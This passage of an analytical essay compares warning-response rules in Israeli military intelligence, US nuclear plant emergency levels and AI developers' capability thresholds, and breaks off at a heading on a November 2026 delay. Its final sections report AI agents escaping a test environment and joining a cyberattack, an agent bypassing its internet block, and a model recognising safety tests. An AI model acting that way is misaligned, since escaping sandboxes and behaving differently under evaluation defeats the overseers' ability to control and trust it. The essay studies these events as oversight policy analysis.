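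The fear of exposing sources had some basis. Years before, Israeli intelligence had learned that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, planned to fire at a patrol boat. The navy withdrew the boat at once, and Hezbollah noticed. Halevi, a former head of military intelligence, had spent much of his career trying to avoid losing sources in this way. One former senior officer told Ilnai that Halevi also used secrecy to keep control of his subordinates. The army's own investigation found that it could have raised readiness that night without exposing its sources.

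Halevi had already seen the harm such caution could do. In March 2023 he learned that Hezbollah was about to send a man across the northern border, and he ordered soldiers to lay ambushes along the fence, but only after dark so that nobody would see them. The man crossed at last light, just before the soldiers were in place, and the next morning he set off a bomb at a road junction, seriously wounding one person.

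The Agranat Commission criticized Zeira, but Ilnai found no sign that the army had ever written down when a commander should risk a source. Senior officers still decided case by case.

They also lacked some of their sources of warning. According to El Balad, an important military warning system was down from late that evening until 5.30, and only some commanders knew this. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had stopped listening to ordinary Hamas fighters well before the war. As with Zeira's devices, a commander who did not know about these gaps could take the lack of warnings as a sign that nothing was happening.

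In 2023, a belief about Hamas led Israeli officials to discount warnings, as the concept had in 1973. They thought that Hamas wanted calm in Gaza and that any large attack would come from several fronts at once. They had obtained versions of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and 2022 but did not consider it realistic. When a sergeant in Unit 8200 warned that the plan was no longer only on paper, a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. Betts had blamed leaders for rejecting correct estimates, but that night the official estimate was also wrong.

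### What a default response would have cost

The army could have adopted a rule to raise readiness on the Gaza border whenever two named signs coincided, unless the head of Southern Command blocked the increase. The signs might have been a wave of SIM card activations and senior Hamas commanders going underground. The army would then have woken the soldiers before dawn, sent them to their positions, recalled the battalion commanders and moved two helicopters south.

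Nobody has published how often those two signs had coincided before. If SIM cards came on every three weeks, a rule based on them alone would have produced about 35 alerts in the two years before the attack. Fabian reports that the accumulation of signs on 6 October was unusual, so a rule requiring both signs would have produced fewer alerts. If it had produced one every two months, or 12 in all, and the higher readiness had saved even 100 of the people killed, the rule would have saved about eight lives per alert.

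That calculation benefits from hindsight, because it counts only the two years that ended in an attack. A planner who expected one such attack in twenty years would have had to accept about 120 alerts, each saving a little under one life on average. That would still justify a short night for 671 soldiers and some cancelled leave.

The rule would not have stopped the invasion. JNS's *IDF was aware of ‘unusual’ Hamas activity hours before Oct. 7* puts the attackers at about 3,800 members of Hamas's elite force and 2,200 others. Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, reports that the army had planned for breaches at eight points and that Hamas used more than 60 routes. But the soldiers would have done better if they had been awake with their commanders present, and nearby towns could have had some warning. The army's investigators thought that commanders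 with all the information might have raised the alert, though only for a small raid. Preparing only for a small raid could also have caused problems. The general commanding the Gaza Division expected at most a bomb on the fence or an anti-tank missile, so he told his brigades to stay away from the fence that morning.

Visible preparations might also have changed Hamas's mind. Israel National News, citing an Israeli newspaper investigation, reports that after 5 a.m. Deif considered postponing the attack because he had heard that Israel was not reacting at all and suspected an ambush. If he had seen troops moving, he might have called the attack off or started it early. If he had called it off, Israel would have counted the alert as another false alarm.

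A larger difficulty is that Finkelman or Halevi could have cancelled the default response, and probably would have, because both thought an attack unlikely and wanted to protect the source. For a measure this small, an automatic response would have been better, or at least a rule that anyone who cancelled the default response had to arrange some other protection for the border.

A regular response to the SIM cards would eventually have revealed to Hamas that Israel was monitoring them. The army could have hidden the connection by also raising readiness on randomly chosen nights. With two random alerts for every one prompted by the SIM cards, the 12 alerts would become 36, or about one every three weeks. A former officer made a similar point to Ilnai about a 2021 operation in which the army gave away its source by bombing only the two tunnels with Hamas platoons inside. He thought it should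 have bombed fifteen.

### Feints against a known rule

An enemy who worked out the rule could trigger the response on purpose. Hamas could, with little effort, switch on a few dozen phones and send its commanders underground for the night whenever it liked. After the tenth alert, the soldiers would be tired and their officers would look for reasons to skip the next one. Egypt's repeated call-ups had that effect on Israel in 1973, whether or not Sadat planned all of it.

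Whether a country can keep following a response rule through repeated feints depends on how much each feint burdens it and its opponent. A full mobilisation takes much of Israel's workforce away from its jobs, while Egypt, with a large conscript army, could call up reservists and send them home many times a year. A rule that mobilised Israel's reserves at every Egyptian exercise would have exhausted Israel before Egypt. Waking 671 soldiers early is a much smaller burden, and Israel could have done it for years against Hamas. Many armies have routinely manned their positions at dawn.

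A warning sign is more useful if the adversary cannot easily fake it. Egypt could stage an exercise by itself, but it could not easily make the Soviet Union fly out its advisers' families, so the evacuation was better evidence than another call-up. The second sign in the Gaza rule, Deif going into a bunker, is weaker in this respect because he could do that whenever he wanted.

Israel had no such rule in either year, and repeated alarms weakened its officers' judgement anyway. The earlier SIM card activations may not have been as harmless as they looked. Army investigators found a record of an earlier date for the attack and reported that Hamas had seen 2022 as a year of great opportunities, according to Ynetnews' *What we've learned*. Nobody has shown that this date matched an activation, but officers that night treated each earlier activation as proof that the next would be harmless. The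 army could have reviewed a written rule after, say, ten false alarms and decided openly whether to change the trigger or reduce the response. Instead, duty officers made that decision late at night by recalling that the same thing had happened the year before.

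## Emergency levels at nuclear power plants

Since 1980, American nuclear power plants have had a rule tying warning signs to a response, which the Israeli officers lacked. When an instrument shows a specified reading, the person in charge of the control room has 15 minutes to declare an emergency and another 15 to tell the local authorities. The plants rehearse this regularly, and the government scores the rehearsals.

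### Three hours at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because they relied on a control panel light that showed only that it had received the signal to close. A gauge also suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

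At Three Mile Island, temperatures, pressures and rising water in a sump pointed to a leak well before 5 a.m. The staff did not declare a site emergency until just before seven, after radiation alarms had sounded, and they raised it to a general emergency at 7.24. Pennsylvania's emergency agency received its first call at about 7.02, three hours after the first fault. By then much of the core had been without cooling water, and part of it had melted.

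The declaration did not settle what anyone outside the plant should do. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, from an inquiry ordered by President Carter, found that some of the written plans were uncoordinated, with different systems for classifying accidents and different guidelines for notifying officials.

Two days later, federal officials in Washington calculated that a release might expose people on the ground to 1,200 millirem an hour. Moments afterwards, they heard that someone at the plant had measured 1,200. They took this as confirmation and recommended an evacuation, but a helicopter crew had taken the measurement directly above a vent, so it did not show the exposure on the ground. The governor first told people nearby to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. More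 than 100,000 other people also left. Very little radiation reached the public.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, rewrote its emergency planning rules in 1980 and cited the accident as one reason.

### Four classes and their triggers

The rules sort emergencies into four classes, and every plant has a list of the conditions that put it in each class. The NRC describes these conditions, called *emergency action levels*, as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers".

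The federal rule (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires a plant to base its emergency levels on instruments inside the plant as well as on radiation monitors. These instruments track conditions such as the pressure in the containment (the shell around the reactor) and the response of the emergency cooling system. The need for them is the main lesson of Three Mile Island, where the radiation alarms came last. The plant must agree its initial levels with state and local governments and get the NRC's approval, then review the levels with those governments every year. To replace the whole scheme, it must apply for a licence amendment, which makes the scheme as hard to change as Kydland and Prescott wanted policy rules to be.

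Plants usually write their levels from templates in *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. One family of levels concerns electrical power, which a plant needs to run its cooling pumps even after the reactor has shut down. The table shows these levels beside the general meaning of each emergency class, based on Limestone County EMA's *Emergency Classification Levels* and Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*.

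| Class | General meaning | Loss of power at an operating reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining | No power from the outside grid for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may do so | Only one source of power left for 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | Functions needed to control the event have failed or probably will | No mains or generator power for 15 minutes |
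| General emergency | Conditions threaten the public | No such power, and either it is unlikely to return within a set time, often four hours, or the core is losing its cooling |

Suppose a storm cuts the power lines to a plant at two in the morning and its diesel generators fail to start. The voltmeters on the circuits that supply the safety equipment read zero, while batteries keep the control room's instruments working. At 2.15 the plant meets the trigger for a site area emergency. The shift manager does not get another 15 minutes to assess the situation, because she is expected to have done that during the first 15. If she can see at 2.05 that the generators cannot be repaired quickly, she should declare the emergency at once.

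She must then notify the state and the counties by 2.30. The plant must also tell the NRC as soon as possible, and no later than an hour after the declaration. If her engineers later conclude that power will not return within four hours, she declares a general emergency and recommends protective action. A common first recommendation is to evacuate everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. If a generator starts instead, she can lower the emergency class once the plant no longer meets the trigger, and she tells the same officials.

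The shift manager has the authority to declare an emergency until a more senior emergency director arrives, and she does not need permission from the company's head office. Under the federal rule, the 15 minutes for classifying an emergency are not a "grace period" in which to repair the fault and avoid declaring. Each class includes a level that lets her declare an emergency on her own judgement, even if no listed reading fits, but no level lets her ignore a reading that does.

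Declaring and notifying are therefore automatic responses carried out by people. Evacuation is a prepared option, because state or local officials decide whether to warn the public and what to tell them. If they decide to issue a warning, the system should reach essentially everyone in the zone around the plant, usually ten miles in radius, within about 15 minutes. If every step takes the full time allowed, the public receives the warning 45 minutes after the instruments first showed the emergency, plus however long the officials take to decide.

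### The dose at which people should move

In its 2017 manual for radiation emergencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises sheltering or evacuation if people would otherwise receive 1 to 5 rem over four days, with action normally beginning at 1 rem. One rem, or 10 millisieverts, is roughly what an average American receives in a year and a half from natural and medical sources. The EPA also advises officials to consider iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland, if a child's thyroid might receive 5 rem.

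A projected dose of 1 rem beyond the plant's boundary is one trigger for a general emergency, and 0.1 rem is one for a site area emergency. But there may be no useful measurements in the first hours, so the EPA expects officials to base their decisions mainly on the state of the plant and whether it is likely to get worse.

The EPA also tells officials to weigh the dose against the dangers of moving people, and gives a population of 50,000 as an example. Sparing 50,000 people 10 millisieverts each would prevent about 25 deaths over their lifetimes, on the usual assumption that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by about 5% per 1,000 millisieverts. An orderly evacuation of healthy people by car should kill far fewer than that. But if a badly organised move kills one in ten intensive-care patients, it would have to spare each patient about 2,000 millisieverts to be worthwhile,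 200 times the dose at which evacuation normally begins.

### How well the drills go

Every plant must hold an exercise at least once every two years, and the NRC (2026) has inspectors observe it under a procedure issued in July. Most plants hold many more drills. The NRC's drill and exercise performance indicator is the share of attempts over two years in which staff classified an emergency, notified the authorities or recommended protective action correctly and on time. If the share falls below 90%, the NRC increases its oversight of the plant, and below 70% it gets involved in fixing the problem.

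NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains where these limits came from. NRC staff reviewed inspection reports on exercises held between 1994 and 1997 and counted 51 failures in about 1,410 attempts, a success rate of 96%. Because they had no direct record of successes, they assumed an attempt had succeeded unless an inspector reported a problem, so the true rate may have been lower.

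The NRC estimates that a full-scale drill contains eight attempts. At a success rate of 96% per attempt, about one drill in four would include at least one failure if failures were independent. The true share may be smaller because failures probably cluster, since a team that misclassifies an emergency is likely to recommend the wrong action too.

The 90% limit has a weak statistical basis. The staff wanted a score outside the normal range, and estimated the standard deviation, a measure of ordinary variation, by taking the square root of the average success rate. This gave them 9.7 percentage points. They subtracted it from 96% to get about 87% and rounded up to 90%, while admitting that the method lacked rigour. By the NRC's own estimate, a plant with one reactor makes about 60 attempts a year, or 120 in the scoring period. The standard formula then gives

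√(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points, so a score of 90% is nearly four standard deviations below the average. A plant whose staff really failed 8% of the time, more than twice the average rate, would drop below the limit in only about one scoring period in six. The limit catches very poor performance but will often miss a plant that is merely worse than most.

A plant can also raise its score by holding extra drills. A plant with 14 failures in 120 attempts scores 88%, but 20 more attempts without a failure raise its score to 90%. The NRC considered capping the number of attempts that count but decided against it because it wants staff to practise. This is reasonable if the aim is to improve staff's skills, though it makes the score less useful for comparing plants. The NRC also worried that a plant might coach one small team and send it to every exercise, so a second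 indicator tracks whether at least 80% of key emergency staff have taken part in drills.

The latest national results suggest that every plant meets the 90% standard. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the country's 95 operating reactors were in the NRC's best category and the other five in the second best. A drill score under 90% would have been enough to put a reactor in the second category, but that is not among the reasons given for the five. Two of them, both at Watts Bar in Tennessee, were in the second category because the plant had failed to maintain its public address system. That kind of failure can prevent staff from telling workers to leave, even if the staff classify every drill correctly.

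### When the emergency was real

No American plant has declared a general emergency, the highest class, since Three Mile Island, so almost all the evidence about that class comes from drills. Plants have declared the lower classes more often in real events.

On 20 March 1990, a truck at the Vogtle plant in Georgia backed into a support for a power line while a reactor was shut down for refuelling. One diesel generator was out of service, and the other started but then stopped. Losing power for 15 minutes met the condition for a site area emergency. Staff declared one 20 minutes after the power failed and restored power after 36 minutes. The blackout also disabled the control room's main link to state and county officials, which delayed some of the calls. Under the current templates, the same loss of power at a shut-down reactor is only an alert, because the fuel heats up more slowly than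 in an operating reactor.

In August 2005, sea grass clogged the cooling water intake at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, and the water fell past the levels for declaring an unusual event and then an alert. The crew dealt with the grass but declared neither, so outside agencies did not activate their plans. They had the water level reading and a written rule, but they were busy with the equipment and did not apply the rule. The NRC issued a finding against the plant.

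Plants also declare emergencies unnecessarily. In a review of 2020, the NRC counted seven unusual events at power reactors and judged that two would probably not have been required under the newer industry guidance. Plants sometimes retract a declaration. Real declarations count towards the drill score, so NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency* (2019) proposes guidance on how to count a retracted one. Declaring an unusual event unnecessarily leads to little more than some telephone calls and paperwork, so the cost-loss rule allows plants quite a few such declarations.

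### Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan at about 3.30 pm and flooded its generators. By 3.42 the operator, TEPCO, had told the government that the plant had lost power. At 4.45 it reported that it could not confirm that water was reaching two of the reactors, and under Japanese law this was grounds for declaring a nuclear emergency.

But only the prime minister could declare a nuclear emergency. Naoto Kan questioned his officials about the legal basis, left for a meeting with other party leaders, and made the declaration at 7.03 p.m. The prefecture, the regional government, issued the first evacuation order at 8.50 p.m. Two of the reactors had lost both their generators and their batteries. American plants have since added an emergency level that requires them to declare a general emergency when a reactor loses both for 15 minutes. Under that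 level, the Fukushima control room would have had to declare a general emergency by about 4 p.m., nearly five hours before the first evacuation order.

Officials then widened the zone again and again.

| Time | Order |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 8.50 p.m. | Evacuate within 2 km |
| 11 March, 9.23 p.m. | Evacuate within 3 km, shelter out to 10 km |
| 12 March, 5.44 a.m. | Evacuate within 10 km |
| 12 March, 6.25 p.m. | Evacuate within 20 km |
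| 15 March, 11 a.m. | Shelter between 20 and 30 km |
| 22 April | Prepare to leave contaminated areas beyond 20 km, mostly to the north-west |

Some families moved several times as the evacuation zone expanded. A parliamentary inquiry later found that only about a fifth of residents of the plant's host towns knew of the accident when the government ordered the 3-kilometre evacuation.

Japan had planned to choose its evacuation areas using SPEEDI, a computer system that predicted where radiation would travel and what dose people would receive. These predictions required a figure for how much radioactive material was escaping, which the plant could not supply because it had lost power. Technicians ran the system with an assumed release instead. The results could still show the likely direction of the plume, but the officials ordering evacuations did not use them. Some people from the town of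 Namie fled north-west and stayed in a district that the heaviest fallout reached on 15 March. The government first published a SPEEDI map on 23 March.

The NRC also relied on projections when it advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave on 16 March. That distance was five times the radius of the evacuation zones it requires in the United States. Its calculations used assumed releases, and its staff wrongly believed that a pool of used fuel had lost its water.

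### Deaths caused by the evacuation

Futaba Hospital was less than five kilometres from the plant. On 12 March, buses took away the patients who could walk, along with most of the staff. Many of the bedridden patients waited two more days, then spent about ten hours travelling some 230 kilometres by bus to a school gymnasium with no medical equipment. Several were dead on arrival. Across the evacuated area, more than 50 hospital patients and care-home residents died during or soon after the move.

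Shuhei Nomura and colleagues followed the residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma, north of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and found that their death rate after evacuation was about 2.7 times as high as before. The rate did not rise at every home, which suggests that how staff moved residents mattered as well as the decision to move them. Local authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have since classed more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, many of them among displaced elderly people. Not all of these deaths were due to the nuclear evacuation, since the earthquake and tsunami also destroyed homes and clinics.

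By comparison, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. There were still good reasons to evacuate. Some of those who left would have received much higher doses if they had stayed, and on the first night nobody knew how large the release would be. The case against moving the bedridden patients so hastily is much stronger, because a few days' radiation in a concrete building, with nurses and supplies, would have been less dangerous to them than that bus journey. The trigger for evacuating the area was sound, but officials applied the same response to everyone inside it.

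### Acting on the state of the plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, published guidance in 2013 on severe accidents at the most common type of reactor. It advises officials to start protecting people near the plant as soon as the operators declare a general emergency based on observable conditions, ideally before any radiation escapes. It advises against waiting for dose projections, which are too uncertain because nobody can reliably predict when a damaged reactor will leak or how much. The IAEA also advises against evacuating patients until it is safe to move them.

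Fukushima supports this advice, though plant readings can mislead too. On the first evening, a gauge at Unit 1 showed water above the fuel when the fuel had probably already begun to melt. The loss of power was much harder to misread, because the control room had gone dark. Equipment failures like this make better triggers than readings that depend on a delicate instrument surviving the accident. Japan adopted emergency action levels after 2011, with zones at about 5 and 30 kilometres, and in 2014 its new regulator stopped relying on SPEEDI for evacuation decisions.

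### Why this is a favourable setting

The EPA's manual lists several advantages that nuclear plants have for emergency planning. The reactor stays in one place and contains a known mix of radioactive materials. Trained staff and local officials practise a response with planned routes, and a release usually comes hours or days after a plant starts to fail. The physics is also well understood, so engineers can calculate roughly how long the water will last if the pumps stop. They do not have to infer how dangerous a reading is from a handful of past disasters, as the analysts who listed Soviet war preparations did.

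Most of the levels concern equipment, so there is usually no adversary who could study the plan and stay just below the trigger. Some cover armed attacks on a plant.

One company operates the plant, and one person in the control room can declare an emergency. The legal duty to declare matters most because the company has a reason to keep quiet, since an emergency brings inspectors and bad publicity. A shift manager can say that the rule left her no choice but to declare, and she has to explain any delay to the NRC.

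Much of this may soon change, because in July the NRC (2026) proposed letting all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, with zones suited to each design instead of a standard size. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, so a smaller zone may be justified. But the new designs have little operating history, so their builders will have to base triggers and boundaries mainly on calculations. NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* points out that state officials can extend protective action beyond the planning zones if an accident turns out worse than expected. If they ordered an evacuation there, they would be moving people who had never taken part in a drill or received the yearly leaflet on what to do, along roads the plan did not cover.

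## AI developers' capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Some AI developers have written thresholds that resemble the emergency levels at a nuclear plant, but they chose the thresholds themselves and did not need a regulator's approval. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and in 2024 sixteen companies announced that they would write such frameworks.

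### A threshold for biological weapons

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these ideas in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version, the developer also promises to delay releasing the model, or stop building it, until the safeguards due at a threshold are ready.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser for somebody making a chemical or biological weapon. Very few people have the necessary knowledge, and hardly any of them want to make such a weapon. The model would make that knowledge available to anyone who wanted it. He imagines a user with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

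The ideal test would give the model to a group of such people, give a control group only textbooks and a search engine, and count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run it, because the successful participants would have made a weapon. A laboratory trial can come close by using a harmless microbe that is about as hard to work with, but it needs a lot of people. If a model really gave each novice a 10% chance, the probability that all of 29 novices would fail by luck is

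0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A developer that wants to be 95% confident that its model is below the threshold therefore needs 29 novices who all fail. If one succeeds, it needs 46 novices in total, with no other successes. Each attempt may take months, and by then the developer will probably have a newer model.

Developers mostly use quicker tests, such as questions about biology. These are much easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle, for when models pass the easy ones.

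If tests suggest that a new model is close to the threshold, the developer has to make sure determined users reliably fail to get the advice. It can train the model to refuse, add separate software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and then ask a team of specialists to try to get round both. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief could remove the refusals. If the specialists extract the advice after two days, the developer does not release the model until engineers have fixed the problem. If the security is too weak to stop a terrorist group, then under Karnofsky's version the developer may not even store the model, so it would have to pause development before reaching the threshold.

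In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The release was imminent, rivals were launching their own models, and Amodei was closing a large investment round. He held the model back for further tests. After almost a week the staff concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called even this short delay painful, which suggests how hard a delay of several months would be.

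### How the frameworks compare

The three companies describe the danger from biological weapons in similar terms, but differ more in what they promise to do if the safeguards are late. Because the companies revise their frameworks often, the table lists the version of each one it describes. It draws on the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and, for OpenAI's exception, Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

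| Framework | Threshold for biological weapons | Response | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep or improve the safeguards in use since 2025 | A firm promise to delay only in certain competitive situations, and only for much more capable models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Safeguards before release | No release, but OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
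| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Significant help for non-experts in developing a known threat | Measures that the company chooses case by case | Pause release or development, or add further precautions |

OpenAI's first framework had four risk levels. It allowed the company to release models only at "medium" or below and to develop them further only at "high" or below. The April 2025 revision kept two levels, "high" and "critical", and required safeguards during development only for "critical". Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework recommend a security level for each threshold, which the first version did not specify.

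Anthropic's three other thresholds cover help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. The research threshold matters because a model that speeds up AI development could bring the other dangers closer before anyone has prepared for them.

A model crosses Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if more computing power and better methods each normally bring a threefold improvement in a year, together they bring a ninefold improvement in one year and an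 81-fold improvement in two. The pace would have doubled if AI improved 81-fold in a single year.

Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other causes slowed it by the same amount. The company decided that it would not. The decision is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it means a developer could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

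### Safeguards without a clear answer

Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it had not established that the model had done so. The safeguards included software that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that the safeguards' costs had been reasonable and that its policy had led it to develop them. The cost-loss rule supports applying the safeguards on such uncertain evidence.

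On 14 May, eight days before the release for which it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, the company also made that standard easier to meet. It no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. The company said that a few dishonest employees added little to a danger that came mainly from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but a nuclear plant could not have changed its rules so easily just before they applied.

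Earlier versions of the policy allowed for uncertainty by requiring Anthropic to act while a model was still well short of the threshold. The original policy set this margin at a sixfold increase in scale, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024 after its staff found that they could not predict abilities well enough to use it. Anthropic had also planned to require stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In the same revision, it downgraded this ability to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and speed up work on stronger safeguards but would not automatically require them.

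By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available before the trial ended. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial with similar problems. It gave 153 novices real laboratory work and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, so the finding could not settle anything about the newest ones.

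It was also becoming less clear whether models had crossed the research threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its most capable systems.

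Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised safety tests as tests about half the time. The researchers who ran the tests told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. The flood plan does not have this problem, because inspecting a river gauge does not change its reading.

A threshold leads to a response only if somebody is willing to say a model has crossed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) gives that authority to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who is in charge of the policy. They judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what to develop and release. After the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, two American senators recommended separating the people who assess a warning from those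 who respond to it. At Anthropic the same people do both, and they also know how much a delay would cost the company.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company replaced it on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. It separately publishes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not.

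Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade governments or other companies to act. Second, the American government had moved towards competition and growth and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND that found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

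The central argument concerned competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

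This argument holds only if a careful developer that stops work raises its rivals' risk by more than the risk it removes. Suppose a careful developer's work carries a 1% risk of catastrophe over the next year and a careless rival's carries 3%. If the careful developer stops, its 1% disappears, so the total rises only if the rival's risk climbs above 4%. That could happen if the careful developer had been producing safety research that the rival used, or had been persuading governments to regulate. Stopping could also lower the rival's risk, because a leading company that keeps building puts pressure on its rivals to hurry. Nobody has measured either effect.

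Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, which is the most likely situation and the one where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

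Critics replied that other people had relied on Anthropic's original promise to stop if it had to, and that this was partly why employees had joined the company and outsiders had supported it. Amodei has since provided some evidence for this. He wrote in a November 2026 essay that many of the people Anthropic hired had joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, quotes the essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the change among actions that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic was. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with his own list, which included holding back a powerful model called Mythos.

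The critics have the stronger argument. Other people can rely on a promise to stop only if it still holds when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models were approaching the thresholds that would have made it hard to keep, as Kydland and Prescott's theory of time inconsistency predicts. Anthropic also conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and added an exception for that situation. Karnofsky had suggested such an exception in 2024, to take effect if a developer that ignored the commitments was close to building more capable models.

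The commitments that replaced the promise have some value. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some cases. The company also sets public safety goals and reports on whether it has met them. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its biological safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. But the company chooses the goals and grades its own results, and missing a goal does not stop it from releasing a model.

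### Pauses that followed security failures

Within months of Anthropic's policy change, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped training some of their most advanced models, although no published capability threshold had required them to.

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that thousands of its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and that hundreds of them had taken part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced new security measures on 18 August. Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. It then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

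OpenAI's new measures failed after 33 days. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The company stopped training again until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). It also halted evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

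Managers found it easier to act on these incidents than on a threshold because the facts, such as whether an agent had reached the internet, left little to argue about. The loss of power at Fukushima was a good trigger for the same reason, while the water gauge gave operators misleading readings. Rodriguez gives a partly different account of one of OpenAI's pauses, attributing it to the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking, so the model's ability may also have influenced the company. But such a trigger works only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI stopped the agents only after they had attacked Hugging Face, and a more capable system might do far more damage before anyone noticed.

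OpenAI at least had a stand-down rule, since it stated what had to happen before training could resume. But it judged for itself when it had met those conditions, and the September failure shows that its August judgement was wrong. The company later said the second pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard.

### The delay of November 2026

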